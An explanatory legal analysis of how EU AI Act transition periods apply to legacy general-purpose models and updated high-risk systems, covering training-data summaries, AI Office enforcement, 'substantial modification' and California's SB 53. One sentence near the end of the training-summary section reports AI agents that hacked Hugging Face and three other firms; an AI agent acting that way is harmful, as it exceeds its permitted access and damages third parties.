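By 2 August 2027, the provider of a legacy model must have technical documentation to give the authorities on request, information for firms that build on the model, a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and a training summary, which is a public account of the content used to train the model. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and other attacks. Providers of models under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from the documentation duties and the need for a representative, unless the model has systemic risk, but they still need the copyright policy and the training summary.

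Firms that have released newer models should have some of this in place already, since the European Commission lets them apply one copyright policy to all their models. Most of the remaining work concerns the individual model, and the training summary is likely to be the hardest part. The people who collected the data may have left, and the firm may not have kept a list of the websites they copied.

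The Commission does not require providers of legacy models to retrain them or make them unlearn particular data where this is impossible for past actions, where some information about the training data is unavailable, or where retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. The provider must disclose and justify each such case in its copyright policy and its training summary. Clifford Chance reads the passage as also giving some leeway over what the summary contains.

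Even with this allowance, a provider will struggle to explain why it has no records of post-training data it gathered in 2026, when it knew a summary would be due the following year. The allowance also does not excuse providers from the safety duties, since they can test an old model for dangerous abilities without knowing exactly which web pages it was trained on.

### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

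The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, could not enforce the rules on them for the first year. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the powers that took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission, acting through the AI Office, can now demand information and documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a provider to correct a breach or reduce a risk. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any firm with a turnover above €500 million. In serious cases the Commission can also restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn or recalled.

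The AI Office prefers to begin with technical compliance dialogues and keeps its formal powers for cases where these are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office used these powers on 24 August 2026 to send its first formal requests for information. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties.

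Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarises a report by the news site Euractiv, reports that the Commission asked selected developers how they prevent model theft, what access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to the evaluators' recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission sent separate questions about copyright, including the training summary, to more than 30 companies. It did not name the recipients.

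Until August 2027, the AI Office cannot fine a provider for failing to meet duties that are not yet due for a genuine legacy model, but it can investigate whether the model is one. If it found that a model released under an old name came from a new pre-training run, the duties would have applied since that model's release, and the provider could already face a fine. The European Commission has warned that providers outside the code of practice, a voluntary rulebook for meeting these duties, may get more requests for information, including about modifications during a model's lifecycle. A dated record of changes would be the natural way to answer such a request.

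The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with AI providers, and another for firms that build on general-purpose models and want to report the models' providers. An engineer who knows that a model presented as unchanged came from a new pre-training run could use the first channel to submit evidence.

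When a provider offers an AI system built on its own model, the AI Office supervises the system too. For such systems, the EU's 2026 amendment lets the AI Office inspect business premises, copy records and order a firm to keep any data and documents needed to check compliance. A firm under such an order could not delete old system prompts or deployment logs that the AI Office needed.

How closely the AI Office examines individual updates will depend partly on its staffing. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that found the planned staffing and budget inadequate and called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

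## How providers have counted their models in EU training-data summaries

Providers rarely explain where they think one model ends and the next begins, but they must take a position on a few points in the training summary. In the European Commission's (2025) template, a provider enters the model's versioned name, its "model dependencies" and the date it placed the model on the EU market. Under dependencies, it must name any general-purpose model already on the market that it modified or fine-tuned to make this one. A single summary may cover several models or versions, but the provider should then give a date for each.

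The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the form mainly as a way for rightsholders to judge what kinds of content a developer used and whether the developer respected the conditions for lawful text and data mining. A publisher can do that for a particular model only if it knows which summary covers that model. The same entries also help anyone checking whether a transition period applies, because a provider that has described a model as new can hardly argue later that it is a legacy model with some extra training.

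### Three OpenAI models and one formula

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) says that the company did not make GPT-5.2 by modifying or fine-tuning an earlier model. It also says that the kinds and amounts of training data it lists apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) use the same wording, changing only the model's name.

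| Model | Placed on the EU market | Summary last updated | Latest data collection | OpenAI models named as sources of synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 30 July 2026 | August 2025 | GPT-5, o-series, GPT-4 family |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 29 July 2026 | February 2026 | GPT-5.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 6 August 2026 | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 |

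If OpenAI means a lifecycle in the Commission's sense, based on one large pre-training run, it has described GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra as three separate models, none of which continues an older one. All three came out after 2 August 2025, so none would have a transition period. However, OpenAI does not mention pre-training runs in the summaries, and outsiders cannot check the claim.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.2 partly on material that GPT-5 had generated, and it listed GPT-5 under synthetic data instead of dependencies. Training on another model's output is different from modifying that model's weights, so the synthetic data alone does not make GPT-5.2 a modified version of GPT-5.

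If GPT-5.2 was a new model, its summary was due when it reached the market in December 2025. The current version is dated more than seven months later, but that is the date of the last revision, and OpenAI may have published the summary earlier, as it did with GPT-5.5. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin that grades the summaries, says in its evaluation page *GPT-5.5* (2026) that it read a version dated 26 June. OpenAI's revision of 29 July is still labelled "v1", so the version number doesn't show whether a summary has been revised. Researchers looking for summaries in early March 2026 found none from OpenAI, so GPT-5.2's would have been late by almost three months or more. The summary for GPT-6 Astra was ready the day before the model came out.

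### Releases the formula could cover

The lifecycle test is easiest to apply to updates that keep the model's name. In August 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna without renaming either. Under the test, such an update needs no separate summary unless the weights come from a new pre-training run.

Releases with a new number are harder to classify. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 and lists no summary for it, so it could be a later release in GPT-5.2's lifecycle. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra could likewise belong to GPT-5.5's lifecycle, and GPT-6.2 to GPT-6 Astra's. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 could not belong to GPT-5.2's lifecycle, because both came out before it and the formula covers only later releases.

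OpenAI published separate summaries for its small models, GPT-5.4 Nano and GPT-5.6 Luna (its version for cheap, high-volume work), which fits this reading. If it pre-trained the small models separately and made the flagships by training existing weights further, only the small models would need their own summaries. Terra, the middle version of GPT-5.6, also has no summary of its own, and OpenAI may have made it the same way as Sol.

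The forms are evidence against treating later models as part of an earlier model's lifecycle. AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026) gives 9 July as that model's release date, so GPT-5.6 had been out for almost three weeks when OpenAI last revised the GPT-5.5 summary. If GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra belonged to GPT-5.5's lifecycle, OpenAI should by then have added the dates they were placed on the market. It gave only 23 April, the date for GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.2 summary likewise omits GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had had several months to add. The documents don't show whether these models fall outside the earlier models' lifecycles or OpenAI filled in the forms incompletely.

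The formula is also weaker than it seems, because it extends only the disclosures on "types and quantities" of data, and the quantities are given in very broad bands. OpenAI ticked "more than 10 trillion tokens" of text for all three models (a token is a word or part of a word). That is the top band, so more text could not change the answer. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, only the video band changed, from between 10,000 and a million hours to more than a million.

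According to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, a provider that trains a model further after release must update its summary every six months, or sooner if the change is material. If later releases in GPT-6 Astra's lifecycle involved more training, its summary should be due for an update by about March 2027. OpenAI could resolve most of the uncertainty in that update by naming those releases.

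### One summary per release or per family

Other providers have divided their models differently. The table counts the summaries the lab had found by early December 2026, including those it had not yet graded, and the models it thought still needed a summary.

| Provider | What one summary usually covers | Found | Listed as missing | Transparency grade | Usefulness grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
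| OpenAI | One named model and later releases in its lifecycle | 7 | 4 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | One release, sometimes under two names | 9 | 6 | C to C+ | D+ |
| Google | A family of models | 2 | 14 | C+ | C |
| xAI | One named model | 2 | 0 | C to C+ | C |
| Mistral | One model of one size | 5 | 2 | C | C |

Anthropic has gone furthest in treating each release separately. Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 each have their own summary, but Mythos 5 shares one with Fable 5, and Mythos 5.1 shares one with Fable 5.1. Mistral, the French developer, published three summaries for the 3-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Ministral 3. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that separate summaries within a family often revealed important differences, including when each model was placed on the market.

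Google did the opposite, using a single document for each broad group of models, such as the "Gemini Pro family". The lab objected that models in a group can differ significantly in how Google trained them, so a rightsholder can't tell which data went into which model. The lab still seems to accept the grouping to some extent, since its list of missing summaries includes six Gemini Flash models but no Gemini Pro model.

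xAI has published too few summaries to show a pattern. Its document for Grok 4.5 is notable for another reason. Maynard, who has compiled a dataset of the summaries, points out that xAI says there that it has not signed the code of practice. Signing the code and publishing a summary are separate acts, and only the summary is compulsory.

These practices do not necessarily reflect a legal position. A provider that files a summary for every release may believe that each one is a new model, or it may find filing easier than deciding which releases count as new models. The lifecycle test sets a minimum, and providers can disclose more often than it requires.

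### The AI Accountability Lab's review

No official register of summaries exists, so the best available count comes from AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a public list with grades. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out the grading method. Reviewers divide each summary into eight parts, such as crawled data, user data and synthetic data, and score each part on up to six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency grade. Accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness grade, which is meant to reflect whether a reader could act on the information.

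GPT-5.6 Luna's summary scored 67.76 percent (C+) for transparency and 47.52 percent (D+) for usefulness. GPT-5.5's summary scored 67.59 and 47.52 percent, similar results as expected given how much of the text OpenAI reuses. Both lost many points on public datasets, where OpenAI names only Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, and doesn't say which editions it used. In the field for the most relevant domains it crawled, OpenAI describes types of website but doesn't name any.

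Small and open developers did best. Pleias, a French company, got A+ on both counts for one summary, and the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus got A and A+. Microsoft's Phi-4 came last with D and F. These grades are for the paperwork, since the lab has no access to the training data and can't check the answers against it. For GPT-5.5, the faults under "correctness" were problems such as date formats, inexact dates and a missing link to the authoritative source.

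In March 2026, only four providers had published training-data summaries, all for small or open-source models, according to ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab*. On 7 August, five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries and thought 20 models lacked one. By early December it had found 80 and listed 46 models as lacking one, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, Sora 2, and Claude Opus 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6.

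The figure of 46 depends partly on how the lab counts models. In August, discussing GPT-5.6, it reasoned that if Luna was the base model for Sol, OpenAI might not owe a separate summary for Sol unless the two differed significantly. But because it thought both probably carried systemic risk, it planned to treat such cases as separate models in future. This policy is defensible for a transparency campaign, but it is not the Commission's test. Under the guidelines, systemic risk adds duties to a model without turning it into two models, and Sol's status as a separate model depends on whether it had its own large pre-training run. The lab calls its list preliminary, and it would be a mistake to cite it as a list of 46 breaches.

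### The dispute over GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties for new models began. In December, the advocacy group Open Future argued in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that OpenAI clearly owed a summary for the GPT-5 family, and that Google and Mistral owed them for Gemini 3 and Mistral's 3-series. OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions of their training data in the models' documentation. The lab has since found summaries for Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 3, the Ministral 3 models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, but it lists none for GPT-5 itself.

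Others had raised the issue much earlier. According to *OpenAI's EU AI Act Statement Skips Training Data*, an unsigned article, Euractiv reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 appeared to lack a summary, and a Future of Life Institute newsletter took the view that models released after 2 August had to comply immediately. The article needs some caution because it also reports that OpenAI's help page had no link to any training summary at the end of July 2026, but the lab had found the GPT-5.5 summary through an OpenAI help page by 9 July.

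The lab does not list GPT-5 or GPT-5.1 as missing a summary either. The only exclusion it has stated that might apply is in its August post, which left out "models for whom enforcement starts in 2027", meaning legacy models. It would be strange if the lab had applied this to GPT-5, because it does list Claude Opus 4.1, which came out on 5 August 2025, two days before GPT-5. An oversight is at least as likely. The lab's page on GPT-5.5 gives the release date as 7 August 2025, which is GPT-5's date, so somebody may have confused the two.

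GPT-5 would be a legacy model only if it came from the same large pre-training run as a model that was on the EU market before 2 August 2025. In its summary for GPT-5.2, OpenAI does not say whether it did, and mentions GPT-5 only as a source of synthetic data. If GPT-5 is a legacy model and GPT-5.1 was a further stage of it, OpenAI has until August 2027 to summarise the training data for both. If GPT-5 is not a legacy model, OpenAI had to publish a summary on the day it released GPT-5.

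### Why a summary may be missing

Legacy status is most plausible for models released soon after the cut-off as upgrades to older ones. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and followed it with Opus 4.1. If Opus 4.1 was the same model with more post-training, Anthropic can wait until August 2027 to publish a summary. Providers can also publish earlier, as Microsoft has done for Phi-1 and Phi-2, which date from 2023.

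An earlier summary may already cover GPT-5.6 Sol, subject to the doubts about OpenAI's forms. There may also be a summary that nobody has found. The lab had to follow several links to reach OpenAI's summaries, which were on a general help page about the AI Act, and found those of Google, Anthropic and Mistral almost by accident. Maynard found six more by searching again, provider by provider.

Some providers are probably just late in publishing their summaries. The six Anthropic models on the lab's list of missing summaries all belong to the 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6 generations, and no model from those generations has a summary. Anthropic may have started with its newer models and left a backlog, or it may consider some of the older ones legacy models.

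The duty to publish a summary applied to new models throughout the year before enforcement began, so a provider with a new model and no summary was in breach even though nobody could yet impose a fine. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), published by Tech Policy Press in March, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz supposed instead that large developers were exploiting a "legal gray area" during that year.

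The providers have said little to help choose between these explanations. On its help page *EU AI Act*, OpenAI states that it publishes summaries of the content used to train its general-purpose models "in accordance with our obligations", but gives no reason for the gaps. This doesn't establish that OpenAI considers GPT-5 a legacy model or thinks the GPT-5.5 summary covers Sol. To find out, someone would have to ask which pre-training run each model came from and when the first model from that run reached the EU market.

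### The AI Office's inquiry

In January 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that the Commission was questioning whether leading developers complied, well before it could act on its doubts. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, described the Commission's approach at that stage as still very cooperative.

The formal requests of August 2026 were partly a response to missing summaries. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Euractiv published the interview on 26 August in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The article added that many developers had so far given only cursory information or none, which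 Euractiv had first reported on 7 August. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

A provider could answer a request for information by showing that a model is a legacy model or that an existing summary covers it. The request is not a finding of breach. If the provider ignores it, the Commission can send another, and failing to answer that one can lead to a fine. In early December the lab still described the AI Office's investigation of the summaries as under way.

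The first formal proceedings may well concern something other than training-data summaries. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission could open investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that month, over AI agents that had hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and three other firms.

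## When an updated AI system loses its transition period under EU law

The lifecycle test applies only to models. The AI Act has separate transition rules for AI systems, which are the products that firms build around models. The rule for high-risk systems depends on updates, so the provider of a hiring tool can lose its exemption through a change that leaves the underlying model legally the same.

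### The exemption for high-risk systems

Under *Article 111*(2), a high-risk system that reaches the EU market before the high-risk rules begin is exempt from them unless its design changes significantly "as from that date". Earlier changes don't count, so no system can have lost this exemption yet. A firm that launched a CV-screening service in 2025 could rebuild it completely in November 2027, and the service would still be exempt in December.

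The original Act set the cut-off at 2 August 2026. While lawmakers were postponing the high-risk rules, the law firm Slaughter and May pointed out in *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* that this date had not moved with them, so systems launched between the old and new starting dates would have had no exemption. The final amendment fixed this by tying the cut-off to the date the high-risk rules begin.

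| System | On the EU market before | When the extra time ends |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk, for a listed purpose such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | At the first significant design change from that date |
| High-risk, in a product under EU safety law | 2 August 2028 | At the first significant design change from that date |
| High-risk, intended for public authorities | The date for its type above | At a significant design change, or on 2 August 2030 at the latest |
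| Part of one of the EU's own large-scale IT systems | 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |
| Generative, for the marking duty only | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

Read literally, paragraph 2 exempts a legacy high-risk system from everything in the Act except the prohibitions. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the exemption more narrowly, as covering only the high-risk requirements. On this reading, a recruitment chatbot from 2025 had to start telling applicants in August 2026 that they were dealing with an AI system, unless this was obvious. The guidelines aren't binding, but the narrower reading makes more sense because the literal one would exempt high-risk chatbots from a disclosure duty that applies to harmless ones.

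### Recital 39 and the meaning of a unit

In 2026 the European Union explained the exemption in recital 39 of its amending law, and the explanation works well for a physical product, such as an AI safety component that stops lift doors from closing on people. If the manufacturer lawfully sells one unit in the EU in June 2028, before the cut-off for such products, that sale exempts the whole "type and model" (meaning a product model, not an AI model). The manufacturer can keep selling identical units in 2029 and 2030 without new certification. If it significantly changes the design in 2031, it must comply fully with the high-risk rules, including a conformity assessment, which is a check that the system meets the requirements.

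This is more generous than ordinary EU product law, which applies to each item separately. A taximeter made after stricter rules take effect normally has to meet them, even if it is identical to one made before then.

A hosted service has no obvious unit. The unit could be the whole service, each customer's account or each copy of the software on a server. The choice makes little difference for new customers, because under recital 39 they can join an unchanged legacy service whether or not each account is a separate unit.

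The comparison with a physical device does not hold for updates. When the lift manufacturer redesigns its component, the units already in buildings stay as they were and remain exempt. The provider of a hosted service usually replaces the software for every customer at once, so no old units remain. A provider could instead keep running the old version for existing customers alongside the new one. The old version should then keep its exemption because its design has not changed, although recital 39 does not address this arrangement.

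Providers also test updates by giving a random share of users the new version. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), says such a test could count either as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. If it counts as deployment, a significant change could end the exemption before the provider has decided whether to adopt the update.

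Recital 39 is also inconsistent. It protects later units as long as the design "remains unchanged", but it requires full compliance only after a "significant change". Correcting a spelling mistake changes the software, but not significantly. Small fixes should not end the exemption, because Article 111(2) itself ends it only after significant changes, and a recital cannot override an article.

### Significant change and substantial modification

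The Act does not define a significant change in design. However, *Recital 177*, which the European Commission reproduces on its AI Act help site, equates it in substance with a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) does define. As CERRE summarises the definition, a change to a system is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it does at least one of these things:

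- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements.
- It modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

The definition is hard to apply to a legacy system. The provider never had to carry out a conformity assessment under the Act, so there may be no record of which changes it foresaw. The system also didn't have to meet the high-risk requirements, which makes it odd to ask whether an update affects its compliance. CERRE points out a similar problem with general-purpose AI systems, which have no assessed baseline either.

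A sensible substitute is to ask whether the update would matter if the requirements did apply. For example, an update would matter if it made a hiring tool less accurate, more biased or harder for a recruiter to overrule. The Blue Guide has a similar test. In CERRE's summary, a modification is substantial if it takes a product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk, and so requires new protective measures. Software updates can count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. A firm may well have a risk assessment from 2026 even if it has no conformity assessment, and some products, such as medical devices, will have been assessed under other EU laws.

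It is less clear whether a new purpose alone ends the exemption. Article 111(2) and recital 39 mention only design, while recital 177 mentions "design or intended purpose". In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys a tool for ranking outside applicants and then also uses it to evaluate its own staff for promotion. The retailer feeds in performance reviews and attendance data and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. CERRE considers these changes together likely to be a substantial modification. If the retailer changed only the purpose, it could argue from the article's wording that the exemption survives, but recital 177 makes that argument risky.

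The retailer in this example is a customer of the tool's developer. Under Article 25, a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, so the retailer would take on the provider's duties for the modified version.

### Changes planned in advance

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to these systems are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial conformity assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. For example, the provider of a hiring tool that adjusts its rankings every week from recruiters' feedback could specify what the tool learns from, how far its error rates may move and which tests each version must pass. The tool would need a new assessment only if it went beyond those limits. The definition in Article 3(23) also excludes foreseen changes, so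 a provider can plan for ordinary scheduled updates too. CERRE notes that this gives providers a strategic choice about how broadly to define the initial assessment.

The exception is hard to apply to a legacy system because the system had no initial assessment in which the provider could plan later changes. The provider could carry out an assessment voluntarily before the cut-off, but a provider that has already shown its system meets the requirements has little need for an exemption. A simpler option is to write a dated description of the system before December 2027, including its test results and the updates the provider expects. The Act gives this document no special status, but it would help the provider show what the design was on the cut-off date and that a later update was routine.

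European Commission guidelines could settle much of this. CERRE reported in June 2026 that the AI Office was working on guidance about substantial modification, but the Commission does not appear to have published any by early December. The 2026 amendment set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on how the Act interacts with product-safety laws, but it set no deadline for guidelines on substantial modification.

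In the meantime, the closest model is the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, which defines substantial modification in a similar way to the AI Act. CERRE describes draft guidance under that law for assessing whether a software update introduces new ways to attack a product, makes new attack scenarios possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. The Commission has since announced practical guidance for manufacturers in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The method applies to AI better than the thresholds do, because the AI Act also covers matters such as bias and human oversight.

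### A new prompt, a new model and a new tool

In this example, a provider launches a service that ranks job applications for private employers in the EU in March 2027. The provider builds the service on a general-purpose model rented from another firm. All the changes below happen in 2028, after the cut-off.

Rewriting the system prompt of a service that ranks job applicants is not a significant change if it only makes the service's explanations shorter or more polite. A new prompt that tells the model to mark down gaps in employment history could push parents who took leave down the rankings, which would make it a strong candidate for a significant change, even if the edit is quick. The prompt largely determines what such a service does, though a provider might argue that it is a setting and not part of the design. CERRE includes prompts that unlock new capabilities among the changes that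 may alter a system's risk profile. It also describes an HR department that changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, which may shift the risks without any new code or training data.

Replacing the underlying model is more likely to be significant, because it can change every ranking at once. CERRE discusses a vendor whose switch to a newer general-purpose model significantly affects a hiring tool's accuracy. In its view, the answer depends on whether the update falls outside the changes anticipated in the initial assessment or the exception for continuous learning. A legacy provider usually has neither to rely on, so it should compare the old and new models on the same applications before switching. If accuracy and error rates for different groups of applicants barely change, it has a good case that the design has not changed significantly.

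The lifecycle test doesn't resolve this question, because heavy post-training can completely change how a model ranks applicants while leaving it legally the same model, and a newly pre-trained model might rank them almost as the old one did.

**A new tool.** A calendar tool that books interviews with people a recruiter has already chosen adds little risk. Adding a tool that sends rejection emails without a recruiter's approval is probably a significant change, because it removes a human check. CERRE's examples of changes that can affect compliance include tools that let a system act more autonomously. A feature that analyses applicants' faces or voices on video would also be hard to defend as maintenance, and it might fall under the Act's prohibitions, which apply to legacy systems too.

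Small changes can also add up. CERRE suggests that the AI Office could require a periodic check on whether minor updates together amount to a substantial modification, though it warns that this would add to providers' burden. (CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series this paper belongs to, but the paper's author alone is responsible for its views.) For a legacy system, the natural comparison is with its design on the cut-off date. If a provider compared each version only with the one before, it could replace the whole system over two years without finding a significant change.

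### When an upstream alias moves

The model supplier may also change the model behind the ranking service without any action by the service's provider, by pointing an alias to a new model or redirecting a stable name, as Google did with "gemini-2.5-pro". If such a change in 2028 significantly altered the rankings, it would be unclear whether the service had lost its exemption.

The wording of Article 111(2) favours the view that a recruitment service can lose its exemption when its supplier replaces the underlying model. The exemption ends if systems "are subject to significant changes in their designs", whoever makes the changes. Job applicants also face the same risk whether the service's provider or its supplier replaced the model. If upstream changes never counted, providers would have a reason to use aliases instead of fixed snapshots, because they could then receive better models for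 years without losing the exemption. The provider also chose the alias, so it arguably accepted in advance that the model would change.

The main argument for keeping the exemption is that the provider designed a service that sends applications to a named model, and it has not altered that "design". If a silent update to the model could end the exemption, the provider might break the law without knowing it and with no time to complete a conformity assessment. This would fit poorly with the aims in *Recital 177*, which include legal certainty and continuity in the use of AI systems. Losing the exemption would also be harsh if the supplier withdrew the update within days, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025, because the Act has no procedure for restoring a lost exemption.

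Under Article 25, a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. Read literally, this could make a supplier that pointed one alias to a new model version the provider of hundreds of hiring tools it had never seen. Lawmakers can hardly have intended that. This is a reason not to treat the supplier as the new provider, but it doesn't show that the hiring tools are unchanged.

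CERRE examines a related case in a hospital. One system estimates each patient's surgical risk, and others use its score to advise on anaesthesia and to decide when to alert staff after an operation. When the vendor recalibrates the risk system under a plan it declared in advance, the alert system may get worse, "even though the system itself has not been touched". CERRE leaves open how to apply the rules and who is responsible.

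The case for counting the change is stronger with an alias than in the hospital, because the hospital's risk score is an input from a separate system, whereas the language model does the ranking itself. The better view is therefore that an upstream update can end the exemption if it significantly changes how the service behaves. A temporary fault in the supplier's servers should not end it, because nobody designed the fault. The provider's ignorance of an update would still matter to the penalty, since the Commission lists negligence and intent among the factors authorities weigh when setting fines under the Act.

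A cautious provider would request a dated snapshot before the cut-off and test any replacement before adopting it. This mostly delays the problem, because suppliers retire snapshots, sometimes on a few months' notice. The provider then has to choose a new model and can no longer argue that the change happened without its involvement. A contract can at least require the supplier to give notice of updates. For high-risk systems within the Act, Article 25(4) requires a written agreement on the information and technical access that the provider needs from its suppliers, but the provider of a legacy system may have to negotiate one without that legal backing.

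### Updates during the four months for marking

Article 50(2) requires providers of generative systems to mark output in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect it as artificial. The duty began on 2 August 2026, but Article 111(4) gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. The extra time covered only marking, so a chat service that had to tell users they were dealing with AI still had to do so from August.

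Many services changed during those four months. If a chat service launched in 2024 and switched to a new model in September 2026, its provider needs to know whether the service still counted as an existing system or had become a new one that should have marked its output from the first day. The European Commission's guidelines describe the extra time but don't mention updates.

The service probably kept its transition period. Paragraph 4 has no condition like the one in paragraph 2 about significant design changes, and the Act applies "substantial modification" only to high-risk systems. Ending the period at every autumn update would also have defeated its aim of avoiding disruption. The guidelines require providers to inform people "throughout the lifecycle of the AI system", which suggests that a system can change and still count as the same one.

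A provider could not use this to cover a separate product that it launched in September under an old brand name. Adding an image generator to a service that previously produced only text is a harder case. The provider can argue that the service was already on the market and generating synthetic content. But nobody was using the image generator before August, so marking its output from the start would not have disrupted anything. On a cautious reading, the new images needed marks at once, while the text did not need them until December.

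The position is clearer if another firm made the change. Under the guidelines, a company becomes the provider of a new system if it modifies someone else's generative system, for example with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name. If it did so in September 2026, it had to mark the output immediately, even if the original provider had until December.

The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, stated that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once all the language versions were ready. The Commission's download page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers 23 language versions.

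Whether an update ended a system's four-month transition period still affects liability for unmarked output from that period, even though the four months are over. The AI Office generally has five years from the end of a continuing infringement to use its enforcement powers over systems that a provider builds on its own model. A provider that relied on the extra time should therefore keep evidence of when its service first reached the EU market and what it changed between August and December 2026.

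## State laws in the United States and other national rules

California's law on the most powerful AI models has no transition period that an update could end. Developers must publish a report whenever they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one, and the law largely lets them decide what "substantially modified" means. New York has adopted the same approach. Colorado instead regulates decisions made with the help of software, regardless of its age.

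### How California counts training compute

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier models", which are broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the compute above which the EU presumes systemic risk. The count is cumulative:

**original training run + later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications > 10^26**

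Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations in 2025, then adds 1.5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning in March 2026 and another 1 × 10^25 in September. The total is 9.5 × 10^25 after the first update and 1.05 × 10^26 after the second, so the September update makes it a frontier model. SB 53 has no express rule for a model that crosses the threshold through updates. The natural reading is that the September version is a "new frontier model", since no earlier version was a frontier model, and that the developer must issue a report when releasing it.

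SB 53 has few of the detailed rules for counting compute in the European Commission's guidelines. Reinforcement learning clearly counts toward the threshold, and that should include the compute spent on generating answers. It is less clear whether the teacher model's compute counts in distillation. If it doesn't, a small model trained from scratch on a frontier model's outputs could be very capable and still fall well below the threshold.

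### A report for each release

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report includes the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

A large frontier developer, meaning one that together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A catastrophic risk is roughly a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers can put all of this in a system card, the document they usually publish with a new model.

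Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Suppose a company released a frontier model in November 2025 and still serves it unchanged in December 2026. The company does not have to report on the model, because it has deployed nothing new or modified since the law took effect. This is true even if serving the old model each day counts as making it available. If the company had substantially retrained the model and released the new weights under the same name in February 2026, it would have needed a report by the release date.

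The effect is similar to the EU's exemption for older high-risk systems, which lasts until a significant change. In California, though, the developer of an unchanged model is excused only from the report. A large developer's safety framework must cover its frontier models regardless of age. Any frontier developer must also report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 15 days of discovering it.

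California can be stricter than the EU about the same update. Under the Commission's lifecycle test, a legacy model keeps its 2027 deadline even after heavy reinforcement learning, but in California the same update could require a report on the day of release.

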